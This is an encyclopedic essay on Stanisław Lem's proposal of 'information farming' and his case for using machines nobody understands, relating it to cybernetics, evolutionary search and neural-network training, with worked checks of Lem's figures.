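# Stanisław Lem's information farming and the problem of machines nobody understands

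## Background: Lem, cybernetics and the growth of science in the 1960s

Information farming is a proposal for automating scientific research that the Polish writer Stanisław Lem made in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). He wanted to breed theories roughly as a farmer breeds livestock. Carriers of information would vary and develop, and only those that predicted real events correctly would survive. He accepted that nobody, including the builders, would know how the results worked, and he thought the method was worth using anyway. Engineers have since built systems by comparable means, above all neural networks, whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers that a training procedure adjusts. People can observe what such systems do but cannot explain how they do it, which many researchers see as a reason to distrust them.

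### Lem and cybernetics

Lem (1921–2006) grew up in Lwów, then a Polish city and now Lviv in Ukraine, and is best known abroad for the novel *Solaris* (1961). He trained in medicine but never took the degree. According to Okołowski's *Stanisław Lem* (2003), he skipped his last examinations in Kraków to avoid becoming an army doctor. Until 1950 he worked as a junior assistant in a seminar on the study of science run by the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski. The seminar received the newest scientific literature, mostly from the United States, and Lem spent whole nights working through it with a dictionary, including *Cybernetics* by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon's theory of information. He also surveyed foreign journals for the periodical *Życie Nauki*, where he anonymously criticised Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics. Okołowski writes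 that this criticism contributed to the periodical's closure in Kraków. The seminar ended in 1950, under Stalinist rule.

Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Wiener came to the subject through wartime work on anti-aircraft guns, which must aim at where an aircraft is going to be. Feedback can overcorrect, so that a mechanism swings ever more widely until it breaks. *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* (Ziemian, 2025), a lecture on Lem's "cybernetic adventures", describes how this problem connected the engineering to physiology. Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness looked like that, and he pointed to intention tremor, a shaking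 that appears when a patient reaches for something.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, on whom Lem drew heavily, built a machine called the homeostat in 1948. Whenever its readings left a permitted range, it switched its own connections to new settings, more or less at random, until the readings returned to that range. Ashby had not worked out the right settings beforehand.

Lem defined cybernetics as "a science of achieving goals that cannot be achieved directly" (p. 92). His example was a device of eight trillion parts, built from a formula that fits into a space measured in thousandths of a millimetre. He wrote that an engineer would call this impossible, yet the head of a human sperm cell carries such a formula. He hoped that cybernetics would solve comparable design problems, even if it took another hundred or a thousand years.

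Lem published *Dialogi*, a book of dialogues on cybernetics, in 1957. *Summa Technologiae* is wider in scope, and its title plays on the *Summa Theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas. Its chapters cover extraterrestrial civilisations, thinking machines, artificial realities and the redesign of the human body. Page numbers here refer to Joanna Zylinska's 2013 English translation. She worked from the 1974 edition, which Lem had revised, so a given sentence may not have been in the book in 1964.

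### The information crisis

Lem wanted an information farm largely because of how fast science was growing. He measured that growth by the number of scientific journals, citing *Science since Babylon* (1961) by the historian Derek de Solla Price. The number had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century, he wrote, stood at about 100,000, and would reach a million by 2000 (pp. 78–79). That forecast is higher than his growth rate implies, since doubling every fifteen years would turn 100,000 journals into a little over half a million by then.

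The number of scientists was also rising. By Lem's figures it doubled every ten years, while the number of discoveries doubled only every thirty (p. 84). Over thirty years, eight times as many scientists would produce twice as many discoveries, or a quarter as many per head. The supply of scientists is also limited. Lem wrote that if the pace held, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years (p. 79). That date is hard to believe, because five doublings multiply a number by thirty-two, so at least one person in thirty-two would already have had to be a scientist. But the argument doesn't depend on the date, since a profession that keeps doubling every ten years must eventually outnumber a population that grows more slowly. Lem expected the curve to bend in thirty to seventy years (p. 85).

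Lem used the terms of communications engineering to describe science as a channel through which a civilisation receives information about the world. Any such channel has a limited capacity. Recruiting scientists adds parallel channels, but the new scientists also produce information, which requires still more scientists. When there is no one left to recruit, capacity stops growing while the amount of information keeps increasing. Lem called this point the "information barrier" or "megabyte bomb" (p. 83).

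Lem thought that planners deciding which research to drop would often be wrong, because useful technology had usually come out of research with no practical aim, and nobody could tell in advance which research that would be. He compared science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. Someone who buys every ticket wins every prize, but someone who buys half of them may win nothing (p. 80). Taken literally, the comparison overstates the danger, since half the tickets, drawn at random, would almost certainly win about half the prizes. Even so, a civilisation that dropped half its research would lose a large share of its discoveries without ever learning which ones.

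Lem also considered the objection that science would still grow after the bend, only more slowly, that sensible planning could keep the main fields fully staffed, and that some topics have always been neglected (pp. 81–82). He answered with the example of energy. A civilisation has to acquire the knowledge needed for its next source of energy before the present one runs out. He argued that if coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, people would hardly have mastered atomic energy in the middle of the twentieth, because the work itself consumed enormous amounts of power (pp. 82–83). Slower discovery is therefore dangerous in a way that counting journals does not show.

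Lem treated the crisis as a game between civilisation and nature, which civilisation could lose, draw or win (pp. 85–87). A draw would mean retreating into an artificial world and living on information produced inside it. An army of artificial scientists would only postpone defeat, since their number cannot grow without limit either. To win, people would have to change how science acquires information. Many cyberneticists looked to the intelligence amplifier, Ashby's idea of a machine that solves problems beyond its makers by selecting among many candidate answers. Lem preferred to extract information from nature without passing it through any brain, human or electronic. He took heredity as his precedent, because living things had accumulated information in their hereditary material long before there were brains to study it. He called the scheme an "information farm" and admitted that it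 sounded "entirely make-believe" (p. 86).

The Polish phrase is *hodowla informacji*. *Hodowla* covers breeding and rearing animals, breeding plant varieties, and growing bacteria or tissue in a laboratory. No single English word has quite that range. "Breeding" emphasizes mating and descent, and "culture" would mislead most readers. Zylinska's introduction explains several of her translation choices, but not "farming". The word suits Lem's usage, since he writes of cross-breeding bits of information and letting them grow into a "mature organism" (p. 251), and elsewhere likens the technologist to a gardener who picks apples without asking how the tree made them (p. 239).

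### The basic terms

A black box is a device that people know only by what goes in and what comes out. A lift is a black box to its passengers, who know that the button marked 4 leads to the fourth floor and don't need to know about the motor. A mechanic can open up the lift and explain it, but Lem was looking for black boxes that even experts could not explain.

Lem used "algorithm" to mean "a ready-made program that predicts everything in advance" (p. 97). In long division, for example, the rule fixes each step before anyone starts. He also applied the term to an engineer's calculations for a bridge, though he noted that the bridge may still collapse under a load the designer never considered (p. 98). Programmers now use the word more loosely, for any definite procedure, including one that makes random changes and keeps whatever works. When Lem wrote that a black box cannot be programmed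 with an algorithm, he meant that nobody writes out beforehand the steps the box will take.

The genotype is the hereditary information an organism starts with, and the phenotype is the organism that develops, including its body and behaviour. Surroundings can change the phenotype without changing the genotype. In Lem's example, a lowland plant grown in the mountains comes to look like a mountain plant, but its seeds produce plants of the original shape when they grow in the lowlands again (p. 252).

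He devised a children's game to illustrate variation and selection (pp. 254–255). Each child in a group puts on a cape, ranging from very light grey to almost black, and runs down a hallway with dark grey walls, past an open window where a marksman waits with a pea-shooting toy gun. Only children who get through without being hit pass their capes on to children in the next group. After some rounds, the capes still in play are close to the colour of the walls. If a factory error produces a few spotted capes, they stand out and the marksman soon removes them, but if someone papers the hallway with spotted sheets, the spotted capes take over. Some children learn to run fast or keep low, which helps them but not their successors, who inherit only the cape and a sheet of instructions.

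The perceptron was the early learning machine closest to present-day neural networks. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced it in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. To train it to distinguish a printed X from an O, one shows it examples and adjusts the weights slightly after every mistake. Lem uses the word "perceptrons" in passing for the senses through which an electronic brain would take in the world (p. 247), and he does not discuss the learning rule in that passage.

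### Evolutionary search and the training of networks

Engineers now have two common ways to get a working system without designing its insides. One is evolutionary search, which is Lem's hallway game run on a computer. The engineer starts with a set of candidates, such as circuits, programs or shapes, and scores each on how well it does the task. The computer discards the poor ones, copies the good ones with small random changes, sometimes combines parts of two good ones, and scores the new set. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

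The other method is the training of a neural network, a web of simple units joined by weights like those of the perceptron. Training starts from random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the difference as a single number, the error. It then calculates, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. Finally it moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

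new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

A system with a single weight, *w*, shows the contrast in its simplest form. The system multiplies its input by *w*. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the best weight is 3. The error is the square of the difference between the output and the right answer, so with *w* = 1 the output is 2 and the error is 16.

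An evolutionary search tries a few random variants, say 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7. Their errors are about 27, 18, 12 and 7. The search keeps 1.7 because it has the smallest error, then scatters new variants around it and repeats the process, without producing any explanation of why 1.7 did better.

Training computes the slope instead. At *w* = 1 the slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 2.6 and the error falls to 0.64. One more step brings the weight to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03.

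The difference hardly matters with one weight but matters a great deal with a million. A random variant changes many weights blindly, and most such changes make things worse, whereas the slopes give a useful direction for every weight at once. The usual way of calculating them, backpropagation, works backwards from the error through the network layer by layer. It came into wide use in the 1980s, long after Lem wrote. It requires the error to change smoothly as the weights change, because otherwise there is no slope to compute. Evolutionary search needs only a score, so it can also work on things that can't be changed gradually, such as whether a wire joins two components.

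Lem's farm is a form of evolutionary search, so an argument about it needs further work before it applies to trained networks. In both methods, people choose the starting material, the measure of success and when to stop. Both also rely on selection by results, which means keeping or adjusting a system according to how well it performs, without specifying how it should work inside. In the example above, anyone can see why 3 is the right weight, but the makers of a network with billions of weights can print out every one and still be unable to explain why the network gives the answers it does.

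## Lem's case for machines that nobody understands

An information farm would produce theories that nobody can explain, so it is worth building only if people can sensibly use something whose workings they don't know. In two sections of *Summa Technologiae*, "The Intelligence Amplifier" and "The Black Box" (pp. 93–99), Lem argued that they can. Both sections are about machines that regulate or think, such as a control system for a factory.

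### A machine cleverer than its builder

Lem began with Ashby's intelligence amplifier, which he compared to machines that amplify muscular strength, such as a crane that supplies the force while its driver controls it. Engineers can build machines a hundred times stronger than a person, and Lem saw no reason in principle why they couldn't also multiply an IQ of about 100 by a hundred, to reach 10,000 (pp. 93–94). That figure has no clear meaning, because intelligence tests only rank people against one another, but the problem that interested Lem doesn't depend on it. An engineer normally plans a machine's actions in advance, and Lem thought this plan limits how intelligent the machine can be. Building something cleverer than oneself this way seemed like trying to lift oneself by one's own hair (p. 94). Lem proposed doing without the plan and treating the amplifier as a black box.

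Lem overstated the limit. Programmers have since written chess programs, rule by rule, that beat the people who wrote them, because a computer can apply the rules to far more positions than a person can. A better reason to give up the plan is that for some tasks nobody could finish writing it. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already made this point in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years if they threw nothing away. He suggested writing a simple program, comparable to the mind of a child, and teaching it the rest.

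### The argument in steps

Lem argued mostly through examples. Put in order, his premises are these:

1. Only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system (p. 99).
2. Nobody can write out in advance, step by step, what such a regulator will do (pp. 97–98).
3. People perform complicated actions, such as jumping over a ditch, without knowing the mathematics that describes them (pp. 95–96).
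4. The brain directs those actions, although its owner cannot observe how it works (p. 98).
5. People already rely on devices that no individual fully understands (p. 96).
6. Engineers can therefore build and use a regulator without knowing its algorithm, as long as the right outputs follow from the inputs (p. 97).

The first premise is Ashby's, and without the second it doesn't imply that nobody will understand the machine. A telephone network, for example, is very complex, but its engineers designed it part by part and can explain each part.

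Lem's main argument is a comparison between two ways of jumping a ditch. An orthodox engineer would refuse to jump until he had measured local gravity and his muscle strength and worked out how his cerebellum controls his movements. The cyberneticist simply jumps, and if he lands on the other side, he has solved the problem (p. 95). Lem thought that the jumper's nervous system does carry out something equivalent to the mathematics. But other parts of the brain handle symbols and formulas, and translating the process into formulas takes extra work that doesn't help him jump (p. 96). An intelligence amplifier could skip that work too. Lem made the same point with the centipede that was asked how it knew which leg to raise after the eighty-ninth. It thought about the question, found that it could no longer walk, and starved (p. 97).

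These examples show that a system can perform well although nobody has written down how, but they are unusually favourable to Lem. Evolution and years of practice have fitted the jumper's body to jumping, and if he fails he only gets wet. He also learns little about other ditches from his success, whereas someone who had done the calculation could say how wide a ditch he would clear. The builders of a regulator need that kind of knowledge, because it will have to work in conditions where nobody has tested it.

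Lem's example of people building such a system is an aquarium of ciliates, which are single-celled animals. Experimenters had fed them powdered iron so that a magnetic field could influence their movements. The field is the input and the ciliates' behaviour is the output, and the experimenters can assemble this system without knowing how a ciliate works (pp. 94–95). However, assembling a system from poorly understood parts is much easier than getting it to do a particular job, and the aquarium does nothing useful. Lem admitted that work of this kind had produced no breakthrough and that many cyberneticists disapproved of it (p. 95).

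The human brain does many jobs well, but Lem himself objected that nature took an enormous time to produce it. A technical evolution that copied the natural one would probably take at least hundreds of thousands of years, and he wrote that he did not know how people should even begin (p. 99). They would have to try every route, including those closed to evolution. He still ended the section by declaring the task half done, since people knew what they wanted and knew from nature that a solution existed. That was too optimistic, because people can know that a problem has a solution without knowing how long it will take to find.

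Turing had a more definite reason to expect faster progress. He compared the structure of a learning machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Natural selection depends on chance mutations, but an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help. Tracing the cause requires some understanding of the machine, which Lem's builders would not have. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it can train a neural network even when nobody knows what any weight contributes. Engineers can train a large network this way in months, so Lem's worry about time no longer applies to such systems, though it still applies to a search that relies on blind variation alone.

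The premise about society is weaker than it looks. Lem wrote that people once understood both the use and the structure of their tools, such as hammers and bows. Division of labour then separated those who use or operate a device from those who understand its design. No living person understands every device in use, but society does, because its members' knowledge combines (p. 96). A passenger in a broken lift can therefore send for a mechanic who understands it, whereas nobody would understand the new machine. Lem presented this machine as the next stage of a long process (pp. 96–97), but people's experience with lifts and televisions can't show that this stage is safe, because somebody has always understood those devices.

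### Unnecessary or impossible to know

Lem gave two explanations of why nobody would know how the machine worked. On p. 97, he wrote that the designer doesn't know, "not because it will be impossible to find out" but mainly because he has no need to. Lem took the same view of the brain. He argued that natural selection gave people no insight into their own thinking because it did not help them survive, and that they must acquire it themselves if they now want it (p. 99). On p. 103, however, he wrote that no one knows the algorithm of a regulator for a whole economy "and no one can know it".

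The difference may be scale. The black boxes of Lem's time were simple enough for an engineer to write down the mathematical function connecting input and output (p. 97). Somebody might explain a larger one with enough effort, but one that managed an economy might be impossible to explain. Lem did not say where the boundary between the two lies.

If the knowledge is merely unnecessary, the builders remain ignorant to save time and money. They can still study the machine after an accident, or before they give it a more dangerous job, and other people can reasonably blame them for not having looked. If the knowledge is impossible to obtain, research into the machine's workings is worthless, and so is a promise to explain it later. People would have to control the machine from outside, by testing it, restricting what it can do and keeping a way to switch it off, or else decide against building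 it.

Lem's reasons on p. 103 do not all support the stronger claim. He wrote that the regulator is very complex, that it works with probabilities and may act differently in the same situation, and that it keeps learning from its mistakes. Randomness doesn't rule out understanding. Nobody can predict the next throw of a die, but people understand how dice work. Conversely, a trained network with fixed weights and no random element always gives the same answer to the same input, yet its makers may be unable to explain the answer. Learning would make any explanation go out of date, but engineers can copy a digital machine at a given moment and study the copy. Lem also wrote that nobody knows a black box's inner states "by definition" (p. 103), but a definition of the term can't show that a particular machine is beyond explanation.

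That leaves complexity, which Ashby had treated more carefully. He called a system "very large" when it was too large for a given observer, with given resources and techniques, to observe, control or predict completely. By that standard, a system too large for one observer may be manageable for another with better instruments. So a machine that is too complex to explain now may become explainable later.

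### The steel mill

Lem illustrated his main warning about opaque regulators with an example from Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics whom Lem took for an American. Beer worked for United Steel. According to the magazine Red Wedge, in 1956 he bought the company one of the first mainframe computers in Britain's private sector to model the business. Lem described Beer's plan for a steel mill with a "brain" that would respond to every disturbance in supplies, demand or costs by reorganising the mill, much as an organism adjusts to its surroundings (p. 101). *Beer's ideas*, a set of notes on his work, quotes a similar account, in which a corporation is a homeostat whose goal is survival.

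Some experts complained that the model had no "religion", meaning that nothing in it ruled out ruthless behaviour. Beer answered that a board of owners above the brain would make the general decisions. Lem thought this only appeared to solve the problem. The brain would still lay off workers or cut their pay whenever the best organisation of the mill required it, and those are moral decisions even if a board has approved the overall aim (p. 102).

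Questioning the machine would not solve this. People can ask a manager, at each stage, what a decision will do to the workforce. Lem conceded that human managers often don't know the distant consequences either, but the black box cannot answer at all (p. 102). It cannot tell when it is doing harm, or to whom, so it can't warn anyone (pp. 102–103). Written rules would help only with harms that somebody had foreseen. If the builders put labour law into the initial program, the machine would treat the mill's workers better, but it might do more damage to competitors or to steel producers abroad (p. 102). Lem noted that Wiener had devoted a chapter to the unpredictable results of such regulators.

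A controller that people fully understood wouldn't report harm either. A program that tracks only costs, output and prices has no entry for an unemployed steelworker. But an engineer could read that program before the mill opened and see what was missing. With Lem's machine, people would discover the harm only after it had happened, and only if someone was looking for it. The jumper example therefore covers only part of why people want to understand a machine. A machine may do its set task well without anyone understanding it, but good results on that task don't show what other effects the machine has.

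### What Turing, Ashby and Beer had already said

Before Lem, Turing expected people to build machines they did not understand. He wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He did not present this ignorance as a danger, and thought the teacher might still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he said the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and since many different machines might do so, he favoured searching partly at random. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

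Ashby started instead with an investigator who is given a black box and wants to know what it is. The investigator changes the inputs, records the outputs and looks for regularities. *The Black Box*, a summary of Ashby's chapter on the subject, explains why this can never reveal the whole mechanism. Shannon had shown that indefinitely many different relay networks can produce any given behaviour, so the behaviour does not determine the connections. Even a complete investigation specifies the box only "up to an isomorphism", which means that it can't distinguish between things with the same pattern, such as a photographic negative and its print.

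Beer went further in practice. He thought that designing the circuits of a self-organising system in detail defeated its purpose, so he looked for materials that would organise themselves. *Red Wedge* describes analogue computers that he and the cyberneticist Gordon Pask made from chemicals in a dish, and one that they made from a pond. Lem's examples of iron-fed ciliates and of solutions whose conductivity changes as current passes through them belong to the same line of work, and he cites a paper by Pask alongside them (p. 95). *The science of the unknowable*, a history of Beer's cybernetics, finds in all his projects the view that the world can always surprise people and that they can never dominate it through knowledge.

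Lem was prepared to accept more ignorance than Turing, Ashby or Beer. Turing's teacher can partly predict the machine, and Ashby's investigator can work out what a small enough box does, even if its wiring remains uncertain. Lem's designer knows neither the wiring nor the function that connects inputs to outputs (p. 97), and has only the machine's record of good results. Lem also extended the question from the laboratory and the firm to a whole civilisation, which would come to depend on devices that none of its members could explain. He saw more clearly than Turing that this was a moral problem as well as a technical one, and he did not accept Beer's view that a board of owners would take care of it.

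### Perceptrons and the limits of human understanding

Later in the same chapter, Lem gave the perceptron as an example of a device that works "more or less" well although no general formal theory explains how (p. 142). The perceptrons he described had a rough equivalent of a retina, connected at random to elements resembling neurons, and could recognise digits and letters but not faces. Lem hoped that better perceptrons would read written material, so that operators would no longer have to translate every task into machine language. He thought that future perceptrons might bring people closer to understanding intuition, though he did not consider perceptrons more accurate models of the brain than digital computers, which could simulate them (pp. 142–143).

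Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, takes these passages as evidence that Lem anticipated deep learning, the training of neural networks on large collections of data. The claim has some basis. Lem thought approximate devices modeled thinking better than strictly logical ones, since evolution had produced them first (pp. 141–142), and his example was the perceptron. But he valued the perceptron mainly as a reading device. He proposed looking for an opaque regulator in biochemistry, living cells and the molecular engineering of solids (p. 99), so he doesn't seem to have expected perceptrons to fill that role.

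Perceptrons also complicate Lem's claim that nobody can program a black box with an algorithm. People wrote and understood the learning procedure, but they did not write the behaviour it produced. Lem saw this difficulty and noted that whether such a machine follows an algorithm depends on whether the word "algorithm" covers instructions that change as the machine carries them out (p. 143). Turing had dealt with the same puzzle by separating a learning machine's permanent rules, which he compared to the Constitution of the United States, from the temporary ones it alters as it learns.

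Lem then asked whether machine thinking could go beyond human intellectual capacity, and considered three answers (pp. 144–146).

The first was that it could not, perhaps because no system can be more intelligent than a human being, or because only natural evolution, through trial and error across a whole planet, can produce a mind. Lem thought this very improbable. He thought human intelligence was probably rather ordinary, since selection had shaped it for a few purposes about a million years ago, and that engineers might reach the same result in another way (p. 144).

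The second answer was that machines could exceed people as a mathematics teacher exceeds a class. On this view, people could always understand and control the machine, just as children can follow Euclid's geometry although they could not have invented it. Lem rejected this as well. He imagined a machine that expressed a theory of society in equations with an enormous number of variables. Readers would first have to learn the theory's language, and each equation might be too large to hold in memory. Lem compared the task to reading all the information in a bacterium, which would divide hundreds of times before a person had finished (p. 146). The machine could simplify its theory, but he expected every simplified version to remain too difficult, even after losing some of the content. He recalled the tale of a king, eager for knowledge, whose sage brought him a library on a herd of camels, then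 a hundred volumes on a mule, and finally a few large books carried by a slave. Each was too much for the king. Lem concluded, as the third answer held, that machines could go beyond both what people have discovered and what they can understand.

This is a better argument for impossibility than the one on p. 103, but it assumes one reader with one memory. Lem had said earlier that society understands devices that none of its members understands completely. A thousand specialists might understand a theory in the same way, each knowing one part, but only if its subject can be divided into parts that make sense on their own. Lem gave a reason to doubt that society can be divided this way. Physicists can study atoms, nuclei and solid bodies separately, but in a society the decisive events may happen among individuals at one time and among masses at another, so nobody can isolate one level and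 leave the rest to colleagues (p. 145).

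## How the information farm was meant to work

Lem described the information farm in "Information Farming" (pp. 237–267), the first part of the chapter *The Creation of Worlds*. If a theory of society is too large for any reader to hold in memory, finding a cleverer reader only postpones the problem. Lem therefore proposed that theories should grow like embryos, in a material that people prepare but do not direct step by step.

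Lem first defined a theory as a system of symbols with its own rules. When someone applies the rules, the results match the successive states of a real phenomenon, at least for the variables that the theory covers (p. 242). By this definition, a theory turns facts into predictions that people can check, but it doesn't have to explain anything. Lem compared the technical terms of nuclear physics to the rungs of a ladder leading to an attic. The attic may hold something precious, such as a new source of atomic energy, but he saw no sense in asking what the ladder means (pp. 240–241). This view makes the farm easier to defend, because a molecule that predicted correctly would do nearly everything he asked of a theory.

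### Too many variables

Cyberneticists were already trying to make computers form hypotheses. The computer would take in data, build rival hypotheses and let them compete (p. 237). Lem cited "An Approach to Automatic Theory Formation" by the computer scientist Saul Amarel (listed as "Samuel" in Lem's bibliography). The title of a related work by Amarel, *On the Automatic Formation of a Computer Program which Represents a Theory* (1962), indicates that such a theory would be represented as a computer program.

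Lem thought that these programs would fail because there were too many variables. He wrote that a large computer performing a million operations a second could go through all the values of five variables in two hours, but that six variables would take thirty thousand such computers several dozen years (p. 238). These figures don't agree if "values" has its usual meaning. Two hours at that speed is 7.2 billion operations, which is enough for five variables with about 94 values each, at one operation per case. A sixth such variable would multiply the work by 94, and a single computer would finish in about eight days.

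Lem gave no source for the figures, and the nearest note is the one that cites Amarel. The figures make sense as a count of possible rules. If each variable can only be on or off, five variables have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A rule assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion, and a computer testing a million a second would need about 70 minutes. Six variables have 64 combinations and 2⁶⁴ possible rules, which would take thirty thousand computers about twenty years at the same speed. That is close to what Lem wrote, and a researcher working on automatic hypotheses might well do such a calculation, but nothing in Lem's notes confirms that he had it in mind.

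Lem's conclusion holds despite the muddle. He claimed that no system, even one as large as the known universe, could deal with more than several dozen variables if it had no information about the connections between them (p. 238). Forty variables with 94 values each have about 10⁷⁹ combinations, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Scientists leave almost everything out of their models. Lem's example is a Mr. Smith, who is bad at mathematics and met his aunt yesterday (p. 239). A model of his brain that included the aunt would be a copy of one man's brain and would reveal little about other brains. A Martian who wants to know what human beings look like would learn more from a blurred photograph than from a sharp portrait of a man with a bulbous nose and a bruise under his left eye (p. 241). So the farm had to find something that matched a phenomenon and then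 work out which variables it could drop.

### The skier and the mathematician

Lem advised against the obvious way to automate science, which is to build an electronic scientist, a "superbrain" with artificial senses (p. 247), because he considered the brain a poor model for the job. A slalom skier's brain controls hundreds of bodily variables well at once, perhaps thousands, because most of the control is automatic, but a mathematician reasoning consciously handles far fewer (pp. 247–249). Lem compared mathematical notation to a fence that a blind person can follow confidently while holding on to it. He saw the great length of mathematical deductions as a sign of weakness, since people need them only because they cannot deal with many things at once.

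Lem did not think that scientists could overcome this by working together. Galileo, Newton, Lorentz and Einstein each contributed to the theory of motion, but one person had to formulate the whole, and no "choir of scientists" could do it for him (p. 249). As a result, even the most general theories, such as relativity, contain few variables, though they apply to a great many cases. The claim that one person must formulate a theory is hard to reconcile with Lem's earlier claim that society understands devices that none of its members understands (p. 96). The two are compatible only if a team can build a device from parts that different people understand, but cannot formulate a theory in the same way.

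Lem listed the weather among the processes that the brain cannot predict accurately (p. 249). Forecasters now predict it several days ahead, using computers that apply physical equations to millions of points in the atmosphere. No forecaster could follow the whole calculation, but people wrote the equations and can read them. A machine can therefore handle many variables without resembling a brain or a farm, if someone already knows the equations. Lem's case is strongest for subjects such as biology and society, where the equations are often unknown.

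### The egg that needs no equations

Astronomers have no general formula for the motion of several bodies that attract one another, but the bodies still move. Lem wrote that nature solves this problem "without math" (p. 250). His main example was the fertilised egg. By his estimate, a mature organism contains about 10²⁵ bits of information at the molecular level. Writing out every chemical reaction in the development from egg to adult would take "quadrillions" of formulae, more than would fit on the surface of the Earth.

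If "quadrillion" has its English meaning, 10¹⁵, this is wrong, because each formula would have about half a square metre. But the Polish *kwadrylion* means 10²⁴, which would leave each formula about a two-thousandth of a square millimetre, so the error is probably in the translation.

Someone who only wants the organism needs none of these formulae. They can fertilise an egg and wait for it to develop into "the required solution" (p. 251). Lem proposed to get theories the same way. But an egg can solve only one problem, how to build another organism of its kind, and it can do so because its ancestors survived for billions of years. Lem accepted that the farm would need different "sperm" and different laws of development, and he treated the natural ones as a starting point (p. 251).

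Lem then looked at how evolution gathers information. As in the hallway game, copying errors supply the novelty, and mainly the survivors pass their hereditary information to the next round (p. 253). He illustrated such an error with a fly that smudges the sentence "boron is a chemical element", so that it reads "moron is a chemical element" (p. 256). The new sentence is less probable, so by a communications engineer's measure it contains more information, but it is false.

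Lem called the engineer's measure "selective" information, which depends only on how many sentences were possible. Choosing one element out of about a hundred takes 6.6 bits, and choosing one word from a language of 50,000 words takes 15.6 bits, whether or not the resulting sentence makes sense. Lem wanted to farm what he called "structural" information, which depends on how the sentence relates to the world (p. 259).

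The farm therefore needed a different rule of survival from nature's, which favours the organisms best adapted to their environment. On the farm, "that which expresses the environment most adequately survives" (p. 259). A snail's shell, for example, protects the snail by keeping the environment out, but that protection would be no advantage under Lem's rule.

Lem explained the change using the example of a gravel riverbed (p. 260). If the river carries stones through a series of barriers with round holes, only round stones arrive at the end. Selection produced them, but they don't represent anything outside themselves. To produce a theory, the selecting device must compare each candidate with some part of the outside world.

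### Carriers and sieves

Lem suggested making the carriers from large synthetic polymers, chain-like molecules that would grow by taking up particles from the liquid around them (p. 264). He needed a material that develops, because a written description stays as it is. A model of an egg with a ball for every atom contains the same information as the egg, but only the egg turns into an animal (p. 263). The procedure has eight steps:

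1. Scholars choose a class of phenomena and the variables that seem to matter, and they collect the first data in the ordinary way (pp. 263, 265).
2. Chemists supply several trillion carriers whose first changes already run in step with one of the phenomena (p. 264).
3. The carriers develop and pass into a container with a sieve, which has instruments trained on the real phenomenon. The sieve encodes the phenomenon's present state in specks of matter and releases them among the carriers.
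4. Carriers whose state matches the specks attach to them and settle out of the liquid, rather as antibodies clump together with a foreign substance in a blood test. The sieve eliminates the rest (pp. 264–265).
5. The survivors go on developing, and another sieve compares them with the phenomenon's next state. Those that pass every sieve together form a model of that one phenomenon (p. 265).
6. The farm does the same for every other phenomenon in the class. Lem supposed that there might be seven hundred million of them (p. 265).
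7. A second generation of carriers then develops in step with the first generation, and different carriers leave out different variables. A carrier that leaves out something important soon diverges from what it is supposed to match, and the sieves remove it.
8. If the carriers that remain have practically the same structure, that structure is the theory of the class. If they still differ, selection continues (pp. 265–266).

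Theories of different classes could then compete in the same way to produce a more general theory. Lem compared the result to the tree of evolution turned upside down, with many separate phenomena at the start and one theory at the end. He thought a theory of everything was beyond reach (p. 266).

Lem wrote that pieces of information should mutate and cross-breed (p. 251), but in his detailed procedure the sieves only remove carriers. He did not explain how the survivors would produce new and better ones, so the starting stock would have to contain the answer already. A trillion carriers are enough to try every combination of six variables with 94 values each, and a million times as many would be enough for only three more variables. The farm therefore depends either on chemists who can make carriers that are nearly right from the start, or on a method of breeding that Lem left out. He did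 suggest that carriers might pass on what they had acquired during their development, as Lamarck wrongly believed animals do, and that this would speed up the work (p. 266).

Timing is another difficulty. A sieve compares a carrier with the phenomenon's current state. To forecast anything, the carrier would have to reach that state before the phenomenon did, and Lem does not mention speed in his account of the procedure. He also wrote that feedback would keep the carriers attuned to the real system (p. 267). A carrier under constant correction may only be following events, as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature. The operators could test this by cutting the feedback and checking whether the carrier still agreed with the phenomenon an hour later.

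### A farm for falling bodies

A small example shows what the sieves can and can't do. A metal ball dropped from a tower falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three. The farm contains four kinds of carrier, whose length stands for the distance fallen. Each kind grows according to one of the four rules below, where *t* is the time in seconds. The people running the farm do not know these rules.

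| Growth of the carrier | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9*t* | 4.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 4.9*t*² | 4.9 | 19.6 | 44.1 |
| 4.9*t*³ | 4.9 | 39.2 | 132.3 |
| 9.8*t* − 4.9 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 24.5 |
| Real ball | 4.9 | 19.6 | 44.1 |

All four carriers pass the first sieve. Only the carrier that grows as 4.9*t*² passes the second, and it passes the third as well.

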